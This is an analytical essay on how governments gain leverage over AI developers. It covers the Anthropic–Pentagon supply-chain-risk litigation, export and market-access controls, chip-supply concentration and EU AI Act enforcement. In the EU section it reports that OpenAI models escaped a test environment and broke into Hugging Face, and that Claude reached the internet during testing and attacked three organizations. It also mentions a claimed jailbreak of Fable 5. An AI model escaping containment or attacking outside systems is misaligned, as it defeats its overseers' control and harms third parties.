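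### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the department now called the Department of War gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

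In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. For three months he exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

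On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and pointed out that other vendors had raised no such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

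Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

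Michael had written the memorandum justifying the designation. He argued that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this episode to Palantir, a defense software company, and to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

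### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. Anthropic challenged his use of section 3252, a military purchasing provision that Congress enacted after 2010, before Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

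Lin blocked the government's measures provisionally on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252's description of an "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. It had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems.

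Lin also struck down the ban across federal agencies and the order to contractors to cut all business ties with Anthropic. She left the department free to choose its own suppliers. Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim, which rested on *Youngstown*, because it had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. *Youngstown* protects a company much better against seizure than against losing the government as a customer.

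The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

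On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that a bad motive was unnecessary. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the military would need new versions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

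Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, which include "sabotage," and concluded that Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile people. In her view, an openly stated contract limit was neither deceptive nor hostile. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting Hegseth's demands and being designated itself.

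The two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law in her case. But on free speech, the courts disagree about why officials acted against Anthropic. Lin concluded that they wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that they excluded the company for refusing a contract term they considered essential, regardless of what it had said about AI regulation.

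CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling gives officials a way to coerce any vendor whose contract terms they dislike. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief on the government's side in the appeals court. One of its lawyers, Joel Thayer, argues that a company may decline military work but can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Anthropic's offer to help the department switch suppliers weakens this argument, because a vendor willing to leave has less of a veto. But the argument still has some force, since replacing a model that many systems depend on takes months.

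### What the dispute cost each side

Under the two rulings, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Those contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies do not have to follow the president's ban. Hegseth celebrated on X, writing "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Michael had already said after Lin's ruling that the label still applied, the Milwaukee Sun reported in September (*Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

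On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case database still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing in mid-November. The company argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

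Congress may also change the law. In July a defense spending bill contained language that would bar officials from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a hearing before Lin.

The contract was small, but Hegseth's order to contractors threatened much more revenue. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the blocked measures returned, it would lose at least half of its revenue from defense-related customers, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by billions of dollars. The government did not rebut this. When the company prepared to sell shares to the public, its prospectus warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*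 (2026). Its October filing still listed the Pentagon among the risks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

The government could not easily do without the company either. While the department was excluding Claude from its supply chain, one of its own agencies, the National Security Agency, was deploying Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos, according to news reports in April. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic engineers have worked inside the agency on cyber operations against China.

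### The Fable 5 restriction and the June order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos 5 model, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The government soon directed the company to restrict access to Fable 5, apparently through the Commerce Department's export control directive that month.

Anthropic said that officials believed they had found a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. Officials gave the company no evidence or details. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud division appears to have alerted the government to the problem. Anthropic maintained that the weakness was limited and did not justify the broad restrictions, which turned out to be temporary.

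Amazon's reported part in this matters because Anthropic depends on it for computing power. A cloud company can see problems with the models it hosts, and it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with regulators. BP's tanker owners could refuse to carry Iranian oil, but they did not inspect it for defects and report to London. According to the Cairo Review, control over releases may end up divided among developers, cloud companies and governments.

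The Fable 5 restriction also went further than the Pentagon dispute. The Pentagon had refused to buy a model that it could not use freely. In June, officials interfered with sales to other customers, although the developer considered the product ready for release. There was no settled procedure for deciding who was right, and officials from several agencies seem to have improvised one.

The administration withdrew a draft executive order on frontier models in late May, then issued a slightly different version in June. The order invited developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials could test them under classified and confidential conditions. It did not require developers to get a license or approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, already ran voluntary tests with several developers.

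A developer can legally refuse to take part, but several AI executives reportedly think the government now expects early access and regular consultation before any major launch. The order contains no penalty, but companies that saw what happened to Anthropic have good reason to cooperate, which makes the voluntary scheme more effective than its text suggests. Outsiders will find it hard to learn what officials asked for, because there is no formal decision to publish or challenge in court.

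### A public stake in OpenAI

In early June, President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI developers. OpenAI has reportedly offered the government 5% of the company. According to the American Action Forum and the Council on Foreign Relations, the idea is still under discussion, with no signed agreement.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would give Washington little formal control. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation has appointed the directors of the business, and the foundation and Microsoft each own about a quarter of it. Unless the government's shares carried special rights, it could not overrule either of them. The stake might bring in considerable money, but only if OpenAI eventually earned large profits or the government sold its shares at a good price.

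OpenAI could gain more than the government from a deal that gives the government a stake in the company. A government that owns part of a company loses money when it harms that company, and it may favor the company over rivals when it awards contracts or approves data centers. Other developers would then have reason to offer stakes of their own.

The history of Chilean copper suggests that this protection has limits. Kennecott sold the state 51% of its main mine there in 1967 and still lost the rest to nationalization four years later, although it was well compensated.

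Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because the same government would profit from a model and decide whether it was safe to release. That is a problem for any argument that public ownership would make AI safer.

### Gradual control or a takeover

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the United States would probably control AI developers through a mix of regulation, oversight and contract conditions. They thought these could meet its security needs without the cost and disruption of owning the companies. The events of 2026 fit this view well, since the government influenced what Anthropic sold and to whom without buying a share.

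The Cairo Review divides the process into stages. Officials first want to know what developers are building, through reports and tests. Next they attach conditions to training, release and access. Later they may bring developers into classified work and direct some of their capacity. A full takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. The essay lists four events that might push Washington further:

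- a model that clearly crosses a dangerous threshold in cyber operations, biology or independent research;
- a major training run or advance that officials discover too late;
- military dependence on frontier models;
- a Chinese breakthrough or similar shock.

Some of these have partly happened. In April, Anthropic itself judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, and the model's use in intelligence work is growing. The Cairo Review nevertheless expects the companies to stay private and come to resemble defense contractors, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

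Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running its own project to build superintelligent AI. But he thought it might do so through contracts or a joint venture with the existing companies, much as the Pentagon works with Lockheed Martin. His forecast differs from the others more on speed and secrecy than on who would own the companies.

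A full takeover has several practical problems. The government would have to pay enormous compensation, and if it bought Anthropic, it would still depend on Amazon for much of its computing power. Researchers might also leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A nationalized laboratory would face the same threat while trying to keep top researchers on government salaries.

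OpenAI employees' threat to walk out worked partly because Microsoft was ready to hire them all. If the government took over all the leading developers at once, their staff would have fewer places to go. The government also would not have to run the laboratories as ordinary agencies. During the Second World War, the University of California operated Los Alamos, the government-owned laboratory where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. A similar arrangement could let an AI laboratory keep its managers and pay scales.

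These examples weaken the claim that a takeover must fail, but neither shows that a takeover would work better than gradual control. Los Alamos was a new project with one customer, while a modern AI company serves millions of businesses and uses their payments to fund its next model. Officials who nationalized such a company would have to keep those customers or replace the money.

### How Beijing steers its laboratories

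Beijing has less reason than Washington to nationalize an AI lab, because it already has more ways to influence one. Chinese developers must register public AI services with regulators and pass security reviews before launch. Officials also influence companies through data rules, government purchasing and partnerships with state-owned companies. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering."

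The Chinese state can also supply the computing power that developers lack. The agency that oversees China's central state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in computing capacity and support AI projects across industry. Under the current five-year plan, the government is to buy computing services and monitor capacity nationally. Private developers with few chips of their own have a strong incentive to join such projects because American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

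Where Beijing does take shares, even a small stake can give it a lot of influence. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a key Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Such holdings are known as golden shares. The American government's 10% stake in Intel is far larger but came without a board seat.

Officials can pressure a company without owning any of it. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market debut of Ant Group, the finance company linked to Alibaba, days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized them shortly before. Ant then reorganized its business under their supervision. Companies in China can sue government agencies, but none could expect a ruling like Lin's against the national leadership.

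Beijing also wants the benefits of private competition. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirmed the place of private firms in China's economy, and the country's AI plans promise better pay for talent and easier access to computing power. The Cairo Review argues that a developer could fall behind, even with plenty of state computing power, if its best people left or its managers spent their time answering to officials. Restrictions on researchers' travel carry the same risk.

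American officials often describe Chinese laboratories as arms of the state. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that these laboratories are deeply involved in China's military industry, and notes that American developers work closely with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. But a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

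According to the essay, Beijing would likely consider harsher measures if a laboratory became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if a model caused a serious security or political incident. It could also do so if war broke out over Taiwan, or if an American breakthrough left China dependent on private firms with other priorities. It might also act if leading laboratories relied on computing capacity it didn't control. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licenses and direct instructions.

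### Sunk capital or security?

American AI companies have sunk extraordinary sums into AI since 2024, and Washington has demanded more of them over the same period. This timing fits the obsolescing bargain, but models were also becoming more useful for hacking and war, so the timing alone can't show which change mattered.

If sunk capital were the main cause, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta should have faced the harshest demands, since they own most of the data centers. Instead, the government made its harshest demands of Anthropic, which rents most of its computing power. The demands also differed from those of oil-producing states. Libya wanted a higher price for its oil, while the Pentagon wanted freedom to use Claude and the officials behind the Fable 5 restriction wanted control over who could access a model.

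The financial deals look more like oil politics, but sunk capital explains them poorly too. Nvidia agreed to share its Chinese revenue because it needed export licenses, and other companies make its chips. Intel fits the model better because it has spent heavily on factories in the United States. But it was short of money and needed the subsidies that the government converted into a stake, so it was more like a company seeking a rescue than one whose successful investments had left it exposed to the state's demands.

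Many of Washington's powers also predate large language models, including the president's power to control exports and refuse contracts. Officials now think they gain more by using these powers, and that perceived gain corresponds to the security value in the calculation with compensation. The state has also come to need the companies more, which gives them some leverage over it, as the NSA's use of Mythos suggests.

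As with oil, the availability of substitutes affected the outcome. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because other developers were willing to accept his terms. If only one developer could supply what the military needed, it could refuse terms more safely in a negotiation, but the government would have a much stronger reason to take control of it.

Sunk costs may still matter more in later disputes. Companies with long leases and large debts need steady revenue, so losing government customers or a few months of sales abroad would hurt them more than it would hurt a company that rents by the year.

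## Market access and joint action: could there be an OPEC for AI?

Washington and Beijing have power over the AI companies based in their countries, but other governments have much less. If the UAE shut down its data centers, for example, the world's supply of compute would not change much. Oil-producing countries were in a similar position in the 1950s, when companies could replace one country's oil with another's. Five of those countries founded OPEC in 1960. Governments that host data centers, supply chips or buy AI could also try to act together.

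### What lets sellers raise prices together

A group of sellers can keep prices high only if it controls a large share of supply and its customers have few substitutes. It must also be able to hold back output cheaply, and its members must keep to the limits they agree on.

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day. In the short run, a 10% price rise makes buyers use 1% less and makes producers outside the group pump 1% more. If the group supplies 35 million barrels, the outsiders supply 65 million and add 0.65 million. To keep the price up, the group has to cut 1.65 million barrels, which covers the 1 million that buyers no longer want and the 0.65 million that outsiders add. That is 4.7% of its output, and its revenue still rises by about 5%.

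| Group's share of world supply | Output cut needed for a 10% price rise | Change in the group's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1.8% | +8% |
| 35% | 4.7% | +5% |
| 31% | 5.5% | +4% |
| 18% | 10.1% | −1% |
| 2% | 99% | −99% |

When a cartel raises prices, the responses of buyers and outside producers grow over several years. After the price rises of the 1970s, customers saved fuel and companies developed fields outside OPEC, so the group had to cut output more and more.

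### OPEC without the UAE

On April 28, 2026, the UAE announced that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+, the wider alliance that includes Russia, on May 1, as Камаева (2026) reported in *Объединенные Арабские Эмираты объявили о выходе из ОПЕК*. Qatar had left OPEC in 2019, Ecuador in 2020 and Angola in 2024. The UAE's exit left 11 members, including Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Iran and Kuwait. The exit could reduce OPEC's share of world crude output from 35% to 31%, according to US government data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

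Members quarrel over quotas because each would gain by exceeding its own. In the example above, suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel and costs $10 to produce. A member with a quota of 3.4 million barrels a day secretly sells another 100,000. The extra oil lowers the world price by about 42 cents. The member earns $6 million a day on the additional barrels and loses $1.4 million on the rest, while the other members together lose about $13 million. If every member does the same, the high price disappears. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut its own output for years to make up for such cheating. It then gave up and raised production, and in 1986 the price fell by more than half.

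The UAE had spent heavily on new capacity that its quota did not let it use, so it had more to gain from leaving than most members. Atkinson (2026) writes in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit* that tension had been growing for years before the decision. Камаева, citing Reuters, adds that Abu Dhabi thought other Arab states had done too little to protect it from Iranian attacks during the war.

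OPEC has not collapsed. Three months after the UAE's exit, Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) found the wider alliance surprisingly able to act, though the conflict over quotas continued. In *A world without Opec*, Mills (2026) expects oil prices to be lower on average but much more volatile if OPEC does become ineffective.

### Could the hosts of data centers form a cartel?

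Countries that host data centers are in a weaker position than oil producers on all four conditions. The United States hosts 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, leaving around 18% for all other countries. Given the responses in the table, a group with that share would lose money by cutting output. Much of the group's compute also belongs to American companies, so the hosts would be restricting output they don't own.

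Buyers have substitutes too, because a company can serve most customers from data centers on another continent. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an essay from the Washington research institution CSIS, argues that cheap energy is making the Gulf states increasingly indispensable to AI's expansion while American developers wait for permits and grid connections. But the essay predates the 2026 war with Iran, and the American share of new compute has risen since.

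Holding back output is expensive for whoever owns the chips, because they lose value even when switched off. A government could avoid this by taxing computing instead of restricting it. The owner would probably keep its existing chips running and pay the tax, much as oil companies kept pumping after a tax rise. But the owner could put its next generation of chips in a country outside the group.

CSIS also points out that a state can't capture compute at any single point, because different states and companies control the chips, software, energy and data centers it depends on. According to CSIS, this rules out the kind of dominance an oil embargo gave producers, though whoever controls one of these inputs can still apply limited pressure. A Gulf government, for example, controls the energy and the site, but if it withholds them, the company still has its software, its model weights and the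 chips it has on order.

The Gulf's two largest AI investors, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, have not tried to bargain together. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes them as building parallel infrastructure in competition, when they could have pooled their computing capacity or bought chips jointly. They had plenty of money to do so, as the seven largest Gulf funds provided 43% of the capital that state investors deployed worldwide in 2025.

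Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have bargained separately with Washington and got different terms. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 in 2024, G42 had to give up its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms. Saudi Arabia kept Huawei in its 5G network and still got approval for chip imports. If the two had negotiated together, Abu Dhabi could have asked for the Saudi terms, but Washington might have demanded that both cut their Chinese ties.

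Hosts also compete by giving up authority. CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies," where foreign governments and firms would keep data and systems in the Gulf under their home countries' laws. Such an arrangement makes sense for a country that wants to attract business, but it leaves the host with less to bargain with afterwards. A group of hosts that wanted to impose conditions would have to forbid its members from offering it.

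Some Gulf states have more leverage over chip factories than over data centers. Qatar supplies more than a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers need, and much of the liquefied gas that Taiwan burns for electricity. South Korea, which makes roughly two-thirds of the world's memory chips, imports about 70% of its crude oil and a fifth of its liquefied gas from the Middle East. Producers that cut off these supplies could disrupt chipmaking, but they would lose the income from them and harm their own plans, since Gulf states are waiting for the same chips.

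### The states that control chip supply

Chip production comes much closer to the first two conditions. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. Ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a single seller gives 100² = 10,000. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

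| Stage | Index | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | A dozen providers |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Several large companies |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | Three companies |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | One company with about 90% |
| Gallium production | About 9,800 | Almost all in China |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | One company, the Dutch firm ASML |

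Akimitsu notes that a high index does not prove market power by itself, because it can reflect efficient firms winning customers. The index is more informative here because chipmakers cannot work around these stages.

A supplier at such a stage can do more damage by stopping sales than by raising its price. If an input accounts for 1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds only 1% to the total, but the chip cannot be made without it. Akimitsu concludes that the danger is losing the input. Because the input is such a small share of the cost, a seller seeking rent could also charge much more before its customers cut their orders. Private companies such as ASML and TSMC would collect most of the extra revenue. Their governments have mainly used their control to decide who may buy, for security reasons.

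The United States controls chip exports through licenses, which the Commerce Department can refuse or grant with conditions. Its rules also cover some chips made abroad with American software or equipment, so they can apply to a factory in Taiwan. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan separately limit exports of chipmaking machines, which makes it harder for China to replace the chips it cannot import.

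An OPEC production cut leaves less oil for everyone and raises the price that all buyers pay. But when Washington refuses an export license for a chip, Nvidia can sell it to someone else, easily during a shortage. Total supply stays about the same, and less of it goes to the restricted country. The closest oil precedent is the 1973 ban on exports to the Netherlands, which the oil companies got around by rerouting oil. Smugglers and companies that rent out chips remotely can get around chip controls too, but they have far fewer original sellers to choose from.

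Members of OPEC sell the same product, so each can replace the others' barrels and has a reason to cheat. The companies in the chip supply chain mostly sell different things that every chip needs. ASML's machines are useless to a chipmaker without memory and packaging, and the Dutch government can stop their sale without South Korea's cooperation. This makes a cutoff easier to organize than an oil embargo.

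Joint pricing by companies at different stages of the chip supply chain could lower prices. Akimitsu cites a 1950 result by the economist Joseph Spengler about a chain of monopolies. Suppose that a company with no rivals sells a component to a chipmaker that also has none. Customers would take 120 chips if they were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Ignoring other costs, the component maker earns most by charging $60. The chipmaker adds its own profit margin and charges $90, so customers buy 30 chips and the two companies together earn $2,700. A single company that owned both would charge $60, sell 60 chips and earn $3,600. The two suppliers would therefore earn more by agreeing to charge less, whereas oil exporters want to agree to charge more.

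### Pax Silica and American control

Washington has tried to organize these suppliers through the Pax Silica Declaration, a State Department initiative on AI and supply-chain security that began in December 2025. CSIS counted ten signatories shortly before the war, including Qatar and the UAE. Japan and South Korea, which make chip equipment and memory, were among the first to sign. The declaration covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and AI models. Signatories promise to look for joint investments and to keep sensitive technology away from rival states.

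It brings together countries with different things to offer, such as minerals, machines, money and electricity, and some of them buy from others. It is not a binding treaty and sets no production quotas or prices. CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, is a better precedent than OPEC.

The United States also has far more authority in this group than Saudi Arabia ever had in OPEC. Saudi Arabia could persuade other members to cut output, or punish them by flooding the market, but it could not license their exports. The United States can directly restrict sales by some foreign companies because they depend on American technology. It doesn't need a vote to do this, and a country's companies would still be bound by the rules if the country left the declaration.

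Cartel members sell less to get a higher price, but a Dutch or Japanese company that loses Chinese customers because of this control gets no such compensation. Its government may still agree because it shares Washington's security concerns or depends on American protection. If either reason weakened, the government would have little commercial interest in continuing.

China has its own leverage through minerals. In 2025 its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts, caused shortages for carmakers abroad. China and the United States each needed something the other could cut off, and that fall both suspended some of their newest controls.

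Such positions may not last. Akimitsu finds that refining is the most concentrated stage of mineral production and that the deposits themselves are the least concentrated, so other countries can reduce their dependence by building refineries. Gallium, for example, is a trace by-product of common aluminum ores. Chip factories are harder to copy, but every refused export license gives China another reason to try. OPEC's high prices had a similar effect by paying for new oil fields elsewhere.

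### The European Union as a customer

Governments of countries that buy AI can set conditions on sales. AI companies have strong control over distribution, as the large oil companies did in 1951, but the government of a large market can exclude their products by law. The European Union has written this power into its AI Act.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The rules apply wherever a company has its headquarters (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control over AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency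 requirements*, 2026).

Companies had to meet these duties from August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. During that year the Commission's AI Office held technical discussions with developers, and the Commission still prefers to start with discussions. If they fail, it can demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce risks. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

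Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

Its first cases may involve OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).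 A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers have contested the Act's reach on this point. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have least authority before a model goes on sale, when some of the most serious incidents can occur.

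The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Each developer the Office supervises can spend far more than it can on lawyers and engineers.

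But the EU has prevented cheating better than OPEC has. Ireland cannot attract a developer by offering looser rules on general-purpose models, because the Commission enforces the same rules in all 27 member countries, and courts can make governments comply with EU law. Members still compete for data centers by offering land, power and tax breaks.

### Would a company leave Europe?

A company that dislikes the rules can comply, stay and risk a fine, or leave. Suppose a fifth of its worldwide turnover comes from the EU, and half of that is profit after the cost of serving customers there. Its EU profit is then 10% of its worldwide turnover. Even if the Commission imposed the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover every year, the company would keep the other 7%. Fines alone would drive it out only if its EU profit were below 3% of worldwide turnover.

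By the same calculation, fines may not secure full compliance. If the company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine each year, the expected cost is 0.6% of turnover. It would save money by ignoring any rule that cost more than that to follow. The power to take a model off the market is a much stronger threat, because it puts the whole 10% at risk.

In past disputes, companies have mostly stayed in the market. In March 2023 the Italian privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check. That May its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice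 for general-purpose models but stayed in the market. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it.

Google did give up a large market in 2010, when it stopped censoring search results in China and redirected users there to its Hong Kong site. But China brought in only a small part of Google's revenue, and censorship conflicted with how the company wanted to run its service everywhere else. A European rule would be more likely to drive a company out if it forced the company to change its model worldwide, because the change would then affect all its sales.

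A company could also withhold its newest model from Europe while still selling older ones there. This costs it less than leaving and puts pressure on officials. European businesses would notice, especially if their competitors elsewhere had the better model. The US government might also take the company's side. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies.

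A company can lose market access every year, unlike a mine or an oil field, so European officials have bargaining power even before a developer has invested on their territory. But Europe can also become more dependent on the developer. A hospital or bank that has built its systems around one company's model will object if a dispute takes that model away, so a law is easier to enforce before customers depend on the model, or when they can switch.

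A European model of similar quality would make the EU's threat more believable. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle-sized economies pool their computing power, researchers and data to build such a model. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They also argue that partners can divide the expense, because training a model costs the same however many people use it.

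Their cost estimates are out of date. They projected that the leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, but the equipment for a one-gigawatt site already costs more than the 2028 figure. Partners could still build a good model a little behind the best, and that may be enough for a regulator who wants to show that customers have an alternative. But the partners would have to buy most of the chips from American companies, under licenses that Washington could refuse.

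## What happens to safety commitments when bargaining power moves

The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but most limits on frontier AI are voluntary promises by developers. These promises are terms in a bargain, and they last only while someone can punish the firm for breaking them or stop it from changing them. Socal's concession in Saudi Arabia was supposed to run for 60 years, but the agreed length did little to protect it once the oil companies could no longer punish a takeover.

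Suppose that a commitment costs a firm k dollars a year to keep. If the firm quietly drops it, there is a chance p that someone finds out and makes the firm lose L dollars, through a fine, lost customers or resignations. A firm interested only in money keeps the commitment as long as

k ≤ pL.

If a safety test costs $5 million a year and dropping it carries a 10% chance of being caught and losing $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million, so the firm has a financial reason to keep the test. If the chance of being caught falls to 2%, the expected loss is only $2 million, and the firm saves money by dropping it. Many people who run AI companies care about safety for its own sake, so they will keep some promises that lose money. But a firm can also rewrite a promise openly, which leaves no breach to discover. Whether the promise lasts then depends on who else has to agree to the change.

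### Who can undo a commitment

| Commitment | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's own policy | The firm's board | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| A contract clause | Either side, when the contract ends or when one can force new terms on the other | Anthropic's two limits on military use of Claude |
| A license condition | The government that issued the license | American limits on Chinese customers' use of chips in the UAE |
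| A law | The legislature, a higher legislature or a court | California's SB 53 |
| An agreement between states | Any member willing to leave | The US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles |

A government can drop a license condition as easily as a firm can drop a policy. Washington attached the UAE conditions in November 2025, and they stopped applying to approved buyers eight months later. Treaties take longer to undo, but states can still leave them. The United States left the missile treaty in August 2019, six months after giving notice.

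SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. But the law leaves most of the framework's contents to the company, so it does much more to protect the public from a company that secretly violates its framework than from one that openly rewrites it.

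Congress could also override state laws like this one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz discussed a leaked federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. He thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would displace so much state law.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their frameworks

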